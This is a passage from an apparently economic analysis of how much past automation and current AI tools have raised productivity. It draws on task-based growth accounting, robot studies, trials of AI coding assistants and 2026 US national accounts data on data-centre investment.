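Official statistics don't include the gap or the baseline. Jones and Tonetti start from labour productivity, which grew by 2.3 percent a year after an adjustment for changes in labour's share of income. Some of this growth came from people concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the rest. The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Concentration adds this rate divided by (1 − σ) to annual growth, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent and σ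 at 0.3, it adds 2.4 percentage points.

That leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent a year, so all TFP growth must come from machines improving faster than people. This requires a gap of at least 3.6 percentage points a year. In the other industries, the gap is at least 3.2 points.

A baseline near zero is fairly plausible. The statistics already exclude the effect of more schooling, and a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

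The calculation also assumes that firms automate costly work first, meaning that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, and therefore expensive, is often easy for machines. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, the results would change as much as if the automation rate were halved.

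### What freezing automation would have cost

To get the 87 percent, Jones and Tonetti imagine an economy in which machines keep improving at their historical pace but never take on new tasks. A car factory would have much better presses than in 1950, but people would still do all the welding. Because σ is below one, the tasks that machines already did would become so cheap that capital's share of income would fall almost to zero, and further improvements in those machines would add little to growth.

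In this economy, annual TFP growth in private business falls by 1.0 percentage point from 1.2 percent, so TFP rises by about 12 percent over 73 years instead of 140 percent.

| Sector | Frozen from | TFP growth per year | Automation rate | Gap, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
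| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

Losses are smaller in the industries frozen from 1987, mainly because those losses have had less time to build up. Agriculture loses less because capital already receives a large share of its income, and that share takes longer to disappear.

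The thought experiment's least realistic assumption is that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could put them to new uses. Companies would have had less reason to improve them, and some of the research might have gone into making people more productive instead. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably shift.

The answer also depends on what counts as automation. In their model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. Suppose a clerk and a machine can each process a form for $3. If the machine then improves by 3.6 percent a year and the clerk does not, after ten years the machine does the job for about $2.10. The 87 percent includes all these later savings. Counting only the savings at the moment of switching would put automation's contribution at zero.

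### How much rests on ChatGPT

No official series records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list 100 to 150 tasks for each sector. Every task on the lists is essential, could in principle be done by people, and existed throughout the period. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

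The results are very sensitive to these estimates and to σ, because both determine how much growth comes from concentrating labour on fewer tasks. The fourth row in the table comes from *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti's (2026) slides for a talk in January, when their preferred σ was 0.5.

| σ | Automation rate | Growth from concentration | Baseline | Gap, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
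|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 3.4 points | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 2.4 points | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.9 points | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.85% | 1.7 points | 0.7% | 1.2 points | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 1.2 points | 1.1% | 0.1 points | near zero |

A loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen without new automation. This is hard to believe, because everything except machines would have had to get worse by almost 1 percent a year for seven decades.

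Jones and Tonetti leave the lost growth blank in the last row, but a gap of 0.1 points, multiplied by a capital share of about a third, can explain only a few percent of TFP growth. Since the figures are minimums, automation might still have contributed much, but the method could no longer show it.

Halving the automation rate would mean that machines did 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent. Historians' estimates could easily differ by that much, depending on what they think it means to automate "management of the factory", one of the example tasks in the instructions to ChatGPT. The January slides mention a check with Google's Gemini, but Gemini was probably trained on much of the same history and could make the same mistakes.

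The headline figure has also changed. It was 134 percent in January, and *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the share of past growth due to automation at around half. The March draft still includes a warning that the numbers may change. The draft's central idea, that growth comes from moving work to things that improve quickly, is plausible and probably important. But the 87 percent figure is best read as a consequence of ChatGPT's history of automation, not as independent evidence for it.

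### Why growth stayed near 2 percent

Automation has contributed much to growth, but more automation has not made growth faster. When σ is below one, better machines lower capital's share of income, and new automation only offsets that fall. The two effects roughly cancelled out for half a century, with the capital share at 35 percent in 1950 and 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000. It then rose to 42 percent in 2023.

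With a capital share of 35 percent, a gap of 3.6 points adds about 1.3 points to TFP growth each year. Once firms have built enough capital to keep up, TFP growth of 1.2 percent raises output per worker by about 1.8 percent a year, close to the familiar 2 percent. It took continued automation just to keep growth at that rate.

The claim that automation raises growth can mean that growth would have been lower without automation, which Jones and Tonetti's accounting supports if the task estimates are about right. It can also mean that growth speeds up as automation proceeds, but American data since 1950 offer little support for that.

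For AI to raise growth, machines would have to take over the remaining work faster than before, or improve faster. At σ = 0.3, annual growth would rise by one percentage point if the share of remaining tasks automated each year rose from 1.7 to 2.4 percent and machines improved fast enough to hold capital's share steady. That increase would be large by historical standards, since ChatGPT's estimates imply rates of 1.6 percent from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 percent from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7 percent since then.

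### Industrial robots

Industrial robots allow a more direct test because their numbers can be estimated from sales records. Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *Robots at Work*, did this for 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robot prices fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by four fifths after adjusting for quality. The average number of robots per million hours of work rose from 0.58 in 1993 to 1.48 in 2007.

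Industries that bought more robots had faster productivity growth, but successful industries might have had more money to spend on robots. To deal with this, Graetz and Michaels calculated what share of each industry's hours in 1980, before robots were common, went to work that robots could later do. Industries with more of this work bought more robots when prices fell, and their productivity grew faster. In an article on the economics site VoxEU, they add that these industries had not been growing faster before robots arrived.

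Graetz and Michaels conclude that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about a sixth of the total. Steam power added about the same amount each year in Britain from 1850 to 1910. Growth at that rate raises productivity by 23 percent over sixty years, but by only 5 percent over the fourteen years of the robot study. Graetz and Michaels also found that each further increase in robots brought a smaller gain.

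*Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) shows that nearly all the robots went to manufacturing. Manufacturing and mining industries added 1.8 robots per million hours, while other industries added only 0.03. The original estimate therefore partly compares factories with schools, farms and building sites, which differ in many other ways. When Bekhtiar and colleagues compare only manufacturing and mining industries, the effect of robots on labour productivity halves. They put the total contribution about a third lower, which would reduce 0.36 points to roughly 0.24.

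Even the lower figure may be too high, because it implies an implausibly large return on buying a robot. *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies* (Cette, Spiezia and Nobile) uses an estimate from Graetz and Michaels in which one more robot per million hours raises output per hour by about 15 percent in industries that use robots. If an hour of work produces $40 of output, that robot adds about $6 million a year, or $3 million if the effect is halved. A robot costs between $30,000 and $100,000. Installation and software cost extra, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

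Cette and colleagues also estimated how much robots contributed in 29 countries, based on what robots cost their owners, and got a much smaller number. They suspect that official prices understate how much robots have improved, or that the records undervalue robots. Both are possible, since estimates of how fast quality-adjusted robot prices fell range from 11 percent a year in the United States to 29 percent in Japan. But factories that install robots often reorganise and buy other equipment at the same time, and the larger estimate may include the effects of those changes.

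More recent data do not show the effect growing. Bekhtiar and colleagues find effects of similar size for 2010 to 2015, but their estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. According to Cette and colleagues, Almeida and Sequeira extended the original data to 2017 and found that the productivity effect more than halved from the first decade to the second.

### Automation that saves little

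Economists call automation "so-so" when it replaces many workers without making the economy much more productive. Self-checkout tills are a standard example. Suppose cashiers' wages come to 0.5 percent of GDP, and tills do the same job for 5 percent less. By Hulten's theorem, TFP rises by only 0.025 percent, though cashiers lose wages worth twenty times as much. If the tills halved the cost, TFP would rise by 0.25 percent, and cashiers would lose the same amount in wages.

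In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue that much American automation has been of this kind. They compared groups of workers who had lost different amounts of work to machines, and found that these losses explain much of the change in pay differences between education groups from 1980 to 2016. They then used a model of the whole economy to show how wages could change this much while productivity rose only modestly.

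Their evidence on wages is stronger than their evidence on productivity, because the productivity gain comes from the model. That gain depends on how much cheaper machines were than the workers they replaced, which is rarely known outside individual firms.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings conflict less with Jones and Tonetti's than they seem to, because the two pairs are mostly counting different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo count what firms save by replacing workers, which Jones and Tonetti's model sets to zero. Most of the 87 percent comes from the decades of improvement that follow. Self-checkout tills will eventually save a great deal if they improve by 3.6 percent a year, but they will remain so-so automation if they barely improve. So a small saving from AI today is a poor guide to the long-run gain if the models doing the work keep getting better or cheaper.

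### The computer boom

The clearest recent acceleration in American productivity came with computers and the internet. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, reports that output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of 1995 to 2004. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years leaves output per hour about 16 percent higher. The later slowdown is what one would expect if the technology raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

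Information technology probably accounts for much, but not all, of the boom. Graetz and Michaels cite O'Mahony and Timmer's estimate that it contributed 1.0 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and 0.6 in the European Union between 1995 and 2005. The estimate comes from growth accounting, which values an input by what firms pay for it. This method can't show whether computers caused the growth, or distinguish computers that replaced workers from those that helped them.

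Where the gains occurred also makes it hard to treat the boom as evidence about automation. Graetz and Michaels cite another study by Acemoglu and co-authors that found US productivity gains were concentrated in the industries that make information technology and largely absent from those that use it. Making much better chips raises productivity even if no office worker loses a task to a computer. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, freezing automation at its 1987 level removes only 20 percent of TFP growth in the computer industry, the smallest share of any sector they examined.

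ChatGPT's automation rates do not explain the boom either. They barely changed around 2000, while productivity growth surged and then halved. Averages over decades could hide a short burst of automation, and machines may have improved unusually fast in those years. Still, a measure that is supposed to account for most growth should help explain the biggest swing in productivity growth of the past forty years.

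### Did consumption keep up?

All these estimates are for output or productivity, but American consumption has kept pace with output over the long run. In the US national accounts, household consumption rose from about 64 percent of GDP in 1950 to about 68 percent in 2023. Consumption therefore grew about 0.08 percentage points a year faster than output, when both are adjusted for inflation with the same price index. Some of the increase is medical care that insurers and public programmes buy for households, which the accounts include in household consumption.

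Because the share changed so little, automation added about as much to growth in average consumption as it did to output growth. On Jones and Tonetti's main estimate, freezing automation in 1950 would have lowered growth in consumption per person by roughly 1.6 percentage points a year, including the effect on capital. With the automation rate halved, the method could not establish more than a negligible loss.

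Consumption also rose as a share of GDP during the computer boom, from about 65 percent in 1995 to 67 percent in 2004, even though firms were investing heavily. Americans could both invest and consume more partly because they borrowed from abroad, and the trade deficit grew from about 1 percent of GDP to 5 percent. The world as a whole cannot borrow from abroad, so a worldwide investment boom could not be financed this way.

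The evidence is less clear on how the gains from robots reached households. The journal version of *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found that robots lowered the prices of what industries sold, which would benefit everyone who bought their products. The 2015 version also found that wages rose. When Bekhtiar and colleagues look only at manufacturing and mining, the effect on prices is no longer statistically significant, and the effect on wages turns negative. If they are right, more of the gain went to factory owners.

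## Evidence from workers and firms

Economists measured the effects of robots and computers long after firms had installed them, but they are studying AI while the tools are still changing, using trials and company records. Most of these studies find that people get more done with AI. The gains are very large for some narrow tasks, such as writing lines of code, but much smaller for finished products, and workers' pay has hardly changed.

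### The first trials

In one of the first randomised trials of ChatGPT, Noy and Zhang (2023) asked several hundred professionals to write short documents, such as press releases and reports, and gave half of them access to the chatbot. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, which means they produced about 67 percent more per hour, and graders rated their work more highly. But the tasks required no knowledge of a particular client or company, so they suited a chatbot unusually well.

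Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the less skilled agents gained the most. If AI mainly teaches weaker workers what stronger ones already know, the productivity gain stops growing once they catch up.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a random subset an AI assistant that suggests code as they type, and these developers completed an estimated 26 percent more tasks than the rest. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

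### When AI made experienced developers slower

METR (2026) reports on two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the early 2025 trial, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (plausible range 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, according to Fortune.

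METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but neither result is clearly different from zero. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

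METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

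Even the early trial had some of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant also found that models had become much more capable within months. The slowdown may well have been real for the tools and tasks of early 2025, but it is an outdated measure of AI coding.

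### Coding agents at two companies

The next tools were agents, which carry out a whole programming task instead of suggesting the next line. Studies of agents usually count pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes and colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who started using agents in early January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never tried the agents to predict how much the adopters would have produced without agents. Over the next four months, adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than predicted, with no clear sign that the gain was fading. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect.

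Microsoft engineers already had older AI assistants, so the 24 percent is in addition to any gains from those. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the newer agents, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the agents. LeadDev reports that a University of Chicago study of a rival agent, Cursor, also found large gains in software output across 1,000 organisations.

At another software company, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The typical pull request also got larger, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

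To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. They attribute a gain of about 46 percent to AI. Two other methods give only 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent is not clearly different from zero. Both of these estimates may be too low because the methods treat the surge of early 2026 as a general change over time instead of an effect of AI.

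By the end, AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's pull requests, but measured output per developer had risen by about half, far less than the tenfold increase that the 90 percent share might suggest. The gain was 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022 and only 12 percent in older ones. This fits METR's early trial, where developers worked on mature projects they knew well.

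### From lines of code to software in use

A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI at every step, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the gains five to seven months after adoption.

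| Step | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work alone on an assigned task add still more code. With all three kinds of tool, developers make 180 percent more commits but publish only about 30 percent more releases.

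Some of these gains may arise because people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a 23 percent increase in commits, which is too small to explain the 109 percent gain from agents.

They attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. In their model, each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. An elasticity of substitution σ of 0.25 between these two inputs best fits the autocomplete data. A 1 percent increase in the previous step's output raises a step's own output by 0.75 percent. These values imply that, if human effort at the later steps stays the same, doubling the code raises releases by 8 percent and an unlimited amount of code raises them by less than 10 percent.

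Agents have already exceeded that limit because they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. How much further they can go depends on what work is left for humans. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical tasks AI is not yet good at, and better models might remove those. Finding out what customers want could be a harder bottleneck to remove.

New software benefits households only if people use it. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's store, Google's store or the Chrome extension store. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

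Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have benefited consumers little so far. This seems right for new apps, but their data do not cover improvements to existing apps or the software that companies write for themselves. People may also take longer than three months to find a good new app among so many others.

### How a gain shrinks on its way to the firm

Much the same happens in other jobs. Suppose AI cuts the time spent on a tenth of a job's tasks by 30 percent. If those tasks take 4 hours of a 40-hour week, AI saves 72 minutes, or 3 percent of the week. Checking and correcting the AI's work takes 18 minutes, which leaves 54. The worker spends 36 of those minutes on other useful work and the rest on longer breaks, so the gain falls to 1.5 percent. If the extra work must then go through two steps that have not sped up, and each passes on three quarters of the gain, the firm's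 output rises by about 0.8 percent.

The biggest loss comes at the start, because AI helps with so few tasks. If it helped with half of them instead of a tenth, the firm's output would rise by about 4 percent. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more to a firm than how fast AI does any one of them.

The best-documented drawback in the coding studies is the extra work of checking code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Reviewers responded by checking less. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, and AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

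It is unclear whether code quality suffered. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later undid. But *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros, in which review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than output. If bugs take months to surface, early productivity figures will be too high.

Firms also have to pay for the AI. Spending on one agent, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026 at the company in He and colleagues' study. At the April rate, that is over $10,000 a year, or about 5 percent of what a firm spends on a developer who costs it $200,000 a year. This expense is small next to a gain of 46 percent, but it would offset much of a gain of 10 percent.

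Workers can also spend the time they save on less valuable work. METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on tasks that people would have done anyway from the time it saves on tasks they take on because AI is available. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If nobody would have spent ten hours on the dashboard, it was worth less than ten hours of work, and perhaps barely more than one.

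This may explain some of the large gains that people report. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even the lower figures may be too high, because developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group.

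Estimates based on records of actual use still have this problem. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, depending on the person. The analyst expects the true productivity gain to be substantially lower, partly for the reason the dashboard illustrates.

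### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for effects of chatbots in official records of pay and hours rather than self-reports. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots, covering 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, including accounting, teaching and software development. They then compared how pay and hours had changed for users and similar non-users since the launch of ChatGPT.

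They found no effect on either, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and people who reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or lay off people at a different rate from other workplaces. Employment of young workers fell in these occupations, as it has in the United States, but firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the fall.

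Pay and hours can stay flat while output rises. If workers get 3 percent more done for the same wage, their employers or customers receive the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test whether this happened, because their data on firms' revenue end in 2022.

A simpler explanation is that there was little gain to share. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put average time savings at 3 percent, the same as in the worked example before any losses. If all of that had gone into pay, the records would probably have shown it. 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other job tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new work such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use.

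The one change in the records is that chatbot users were more likely to move to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few people moved to affect average earnings. AI may have helped those who did move to do jobs they could not do before, but ambitious people may also be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

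Direct evidence on firms' revenue is scarce. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which many firms had adopted generative AI but few saw much effect on employment or on productivity measured by revenue. The survey reports managers' impressions, and managers may judge AI's effects no better than METR's developers did.

### From levels to growth

A trial compares output with and without AI at one point in time, so it measures AI's effect on the level of output. AI keeps adding to growth only if that gain keeps rising.

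Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring such a rise, because they apply the same method to successive tools. Developers published about 10 percent more releases with the autocomplete tools of 2022, and about 30 percent more with all the tools of 2025. A developer who moved from the first to the second over three years would have increased their output by about 6 percent a year. This estimate is rough because different people adopted each tool. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so 6 percent annual growth there would directly add only about 0.1 percentage points to national growth.

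Better models probably drive part of the rise. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits increased sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release or two others, but only 36 developers at their company still worked without AI after the last of these releases, too few for a precise comparison.

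Comparing AI users with non-users will get harder as non-users disappear, and it misses effects on both groups. If an AI reviewer speeds up a whole company, the comparison shows no gain. The comparison can also overstate the gain to the economy, because a firm that uses AI to win customers from its rivals becomes more productive even if the economy as a whole gains little.

Most of the evidence is also old by the standards of AI. METR notes that nearly all the relevant experiments used data from 2024 or earlier. The Danish survey predates the wide use of coding agents, and the newest data in these studies, from the app stores, end in May 2026. A small effect in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the effect is small now. Labour markets have changed little so far, which fits both the modest and the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*,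 by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also reports only small effects on national productivity so far.

Nearly all these studies concern AI that helps people, whereas the models of explosive growth depend on AI that replaces them. Output per developer would stop being a useful measure if AI completed whole projects without developers. A more informative measure would be how much finished work no person has written, checked or approved. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent in just over a year.

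## Evidence from national accounts

If AI makes workers and firms more productive, national statistics should eventually show more output per hour of work. American statistics for 2026 show a lot of AI-related activity, but most of it is spending on chips and data centres. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but most of the pickup came too early for generative AI to have caused it.

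In a November 2026 staff paper, Carollo and three other economists at the US Federal Reserve find that investment in data centres has surged and that firms have adopted AI rapidly, though most use it lightly. They find only small effects on productivity so far, but expect large and lasting ones in time. They did most of the analysis in June, so the summer figures are a useful check on it.

### The latest figures

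Those figures are less impressive than they first look, because quarterly growth rates vary widely. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September. This means output rose by 1.1 percent in three months, a pace that would add 4.3 percent over a year. Growth was 2.2 percent in the second quarter, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts a rate of only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025.

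The table shows output per hour and related figures from *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' December release. "Nonfarm business" covers most of the private economy.

| | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Output, nonfarm business | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Hours worked | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Output per hour | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, after inflation | 1.0% | 0.7% |
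| Output per hour, manufacturing | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| Output per hour, nonfinancial corporations | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The 4.9 percent rise in output per hour was the largest since 2020. Over the whole year, though, output per hour grew by 2.4 percent, close to its average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

The productivity growth figure for nonfinancial corporations is twice as high, but it may not be reliable evidence of an AI boom. Statisticians calculate these companies' output from the incomes they generate, including profits, and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent over the year. Early profit data are often revised, and such a large productivity gain is hard to reconcile with flat productivity in manufacturing and growth of 2.4 percent in business as a whole.

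Even the broader figure changed considerably within weeks. The first estimate for the quarter was 3.6 percent, and BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the original figure for the year. Part of the revision came from software. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA had new data on software prices. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to get the quantity of software, so a lower index raises measured output without any change in spending or in the amount of software actually written. By a rough calculation, software and other intellectual property account for about a third of the revision to GDP growth.

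Together, the revisions raised the year's productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, about as much as AI's entire contribution to TFP by mid-2026 in the model of Korinek and colleagues.

Consumption also grew quickly over the summer. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese news report on the revised accounts, puts the annual growth rate of real consumer spending at 4.2 percent, up from a first estimate of 3.8 percent. Spending per person grew slightly more slowly. Growth then stalled. BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) reports that real consumer spending rose by 0.1 percent in September and fell very slightly in October.

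### A pickup that began too early

Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. As a result, productivity is about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost halfway through the period, and firms took longer still to adopt it. Carollo and colleagues therefore attribute most of the faster growth to factors that came before generative AI.

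A simple calculation supports them. If AI cuts the time a piece of work takes by 30 percent, people would have to start using it for another 2.7 percent of all work every year to add 0.8 points to productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues' readings for mid-2026 imply that AI was involved in only about 1.4 percent of all human work, counting all adoption since it first appeared. That would have raised output per hour by about 0.4 percent in total, a small part of the 5 percent.

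The main uncertainty in this calculation is how much people use AI, and survey estimates differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals said in November that they used generative AI for work. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers by research teams in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI.

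These answers conflict less than they appear to. Most firms are tiny, and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. In an economy with 10 firms of 100 workers and 90 firms of 5 workers, if all the large firms and 8 of the small ones use AI, the adoption rate is 18 percent, but those firms employ 72 percent of the workforce. The surveys also ask different questions, and a manager can truthfully answer yes to some of them if anyone in the company uses a chatbot.

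None of these percentages measures how much work AI does. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found adoption "widespread but shallow", which is similar to what economists told the Federal Reserve's Kevin Warsh. Depth matters more for productivity. An economy where every worker uses AI for 1 percent of the day gains no more than one where a tenth of workers use it for 10 percent of the day.

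### What building data centres adds to GDP

Headlines about AI-driven growth often merge the demand created by building data centres with the productivity gains from using AI. Building a data centre adds to demand during construction, even if nobody ever uses it, whereas AI raises productivity only when people or firms get more done with it. The construction effect is already large, but it is a poor guide to the effect on productivity.

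To estimate how much a type of spending contributes to GDP growth, economists multiply its share of GDP by its growth rate. Gulf Times' *Robust consumer spending, AI-related investment power US economy in third quarter* (2026), a Reuters report on the first estimate of third-quarter GDP, reports that business spending on equipment grew at a 20.9 percent rate. Equipment is about 5.5 percent of GDP, so it added 1.16 percentage points to growth, the most in six years.

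Equipment investment also includes goods unrelated to AI, such as tractors. The national accounts have no category for AI investment, so forecasters add up the categories that seem most relevant, usually computers, software and data-centre buildings. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that before the revision, investment over the summer grew at a rate of 37.4 percent in computers and related equipment and 9.6 percent in software. One estimate made this way puts AI investment's contribution to American growth in 2026 at about 1.3 percentage points.

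This is a gross figure that includes spending on imports, and much of the money goes abroad. When an American company spends $30,000 on a chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000. But GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the $30,000 as an import, and the purchase adds nothing to GDP. The subtraction removes foreign production that the accounts have already counted as American spending, and doesn't mean that imports harm the economy.

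If 60 percent of AI investment went on imports, the contribution of 1.3 points would shrink to about 0.5. The share is uncertain because trade statistics don't record whether a chip ends up in a data centre, a car or a warehouse. Some of the price of a foreign-made chip may also pay for American design. But the rough size of the correction is clear. In the first estimate for the third quarter, imports of all kinds took 2.64 points off growth. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes most of the widening trade deficit to computer chips and related products.

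Even the net figure overstates how much slower growth would have been without AI, because data centres use builders and electricians who could have worked on houses. Baker notes that investment in other business structures has been falling since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. Housing construction also fell, though high mortgage rates would have held it back anyway. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weaker housing investment has offset the surge in data centre investment for now.

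The contribution also depends on investment continuing to rise. If AI investment is 3 percent of GDP and grows by 40 percent in a year, it adds 1.2 points to growth. If it then stays at that level for another year, it adds nothing, and if it falls by a quarter, it subtracts about a point. Investment may keep rising for some time, as 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve paper, puts planned data-centre investment above $1 trillion.

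Households are paying for some of the boom through higher prices. Computer prices fell for decades, but Baker reports that they rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter. Carollo and colleagues find that higher prices for software and for data-centre inputs such as memory chips have raised overall inflation. The higher software prices may partly reflect new AI features, which would give buyers something for their money, but people who need more memory for a home computer are worse off.

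### Why households are spending more

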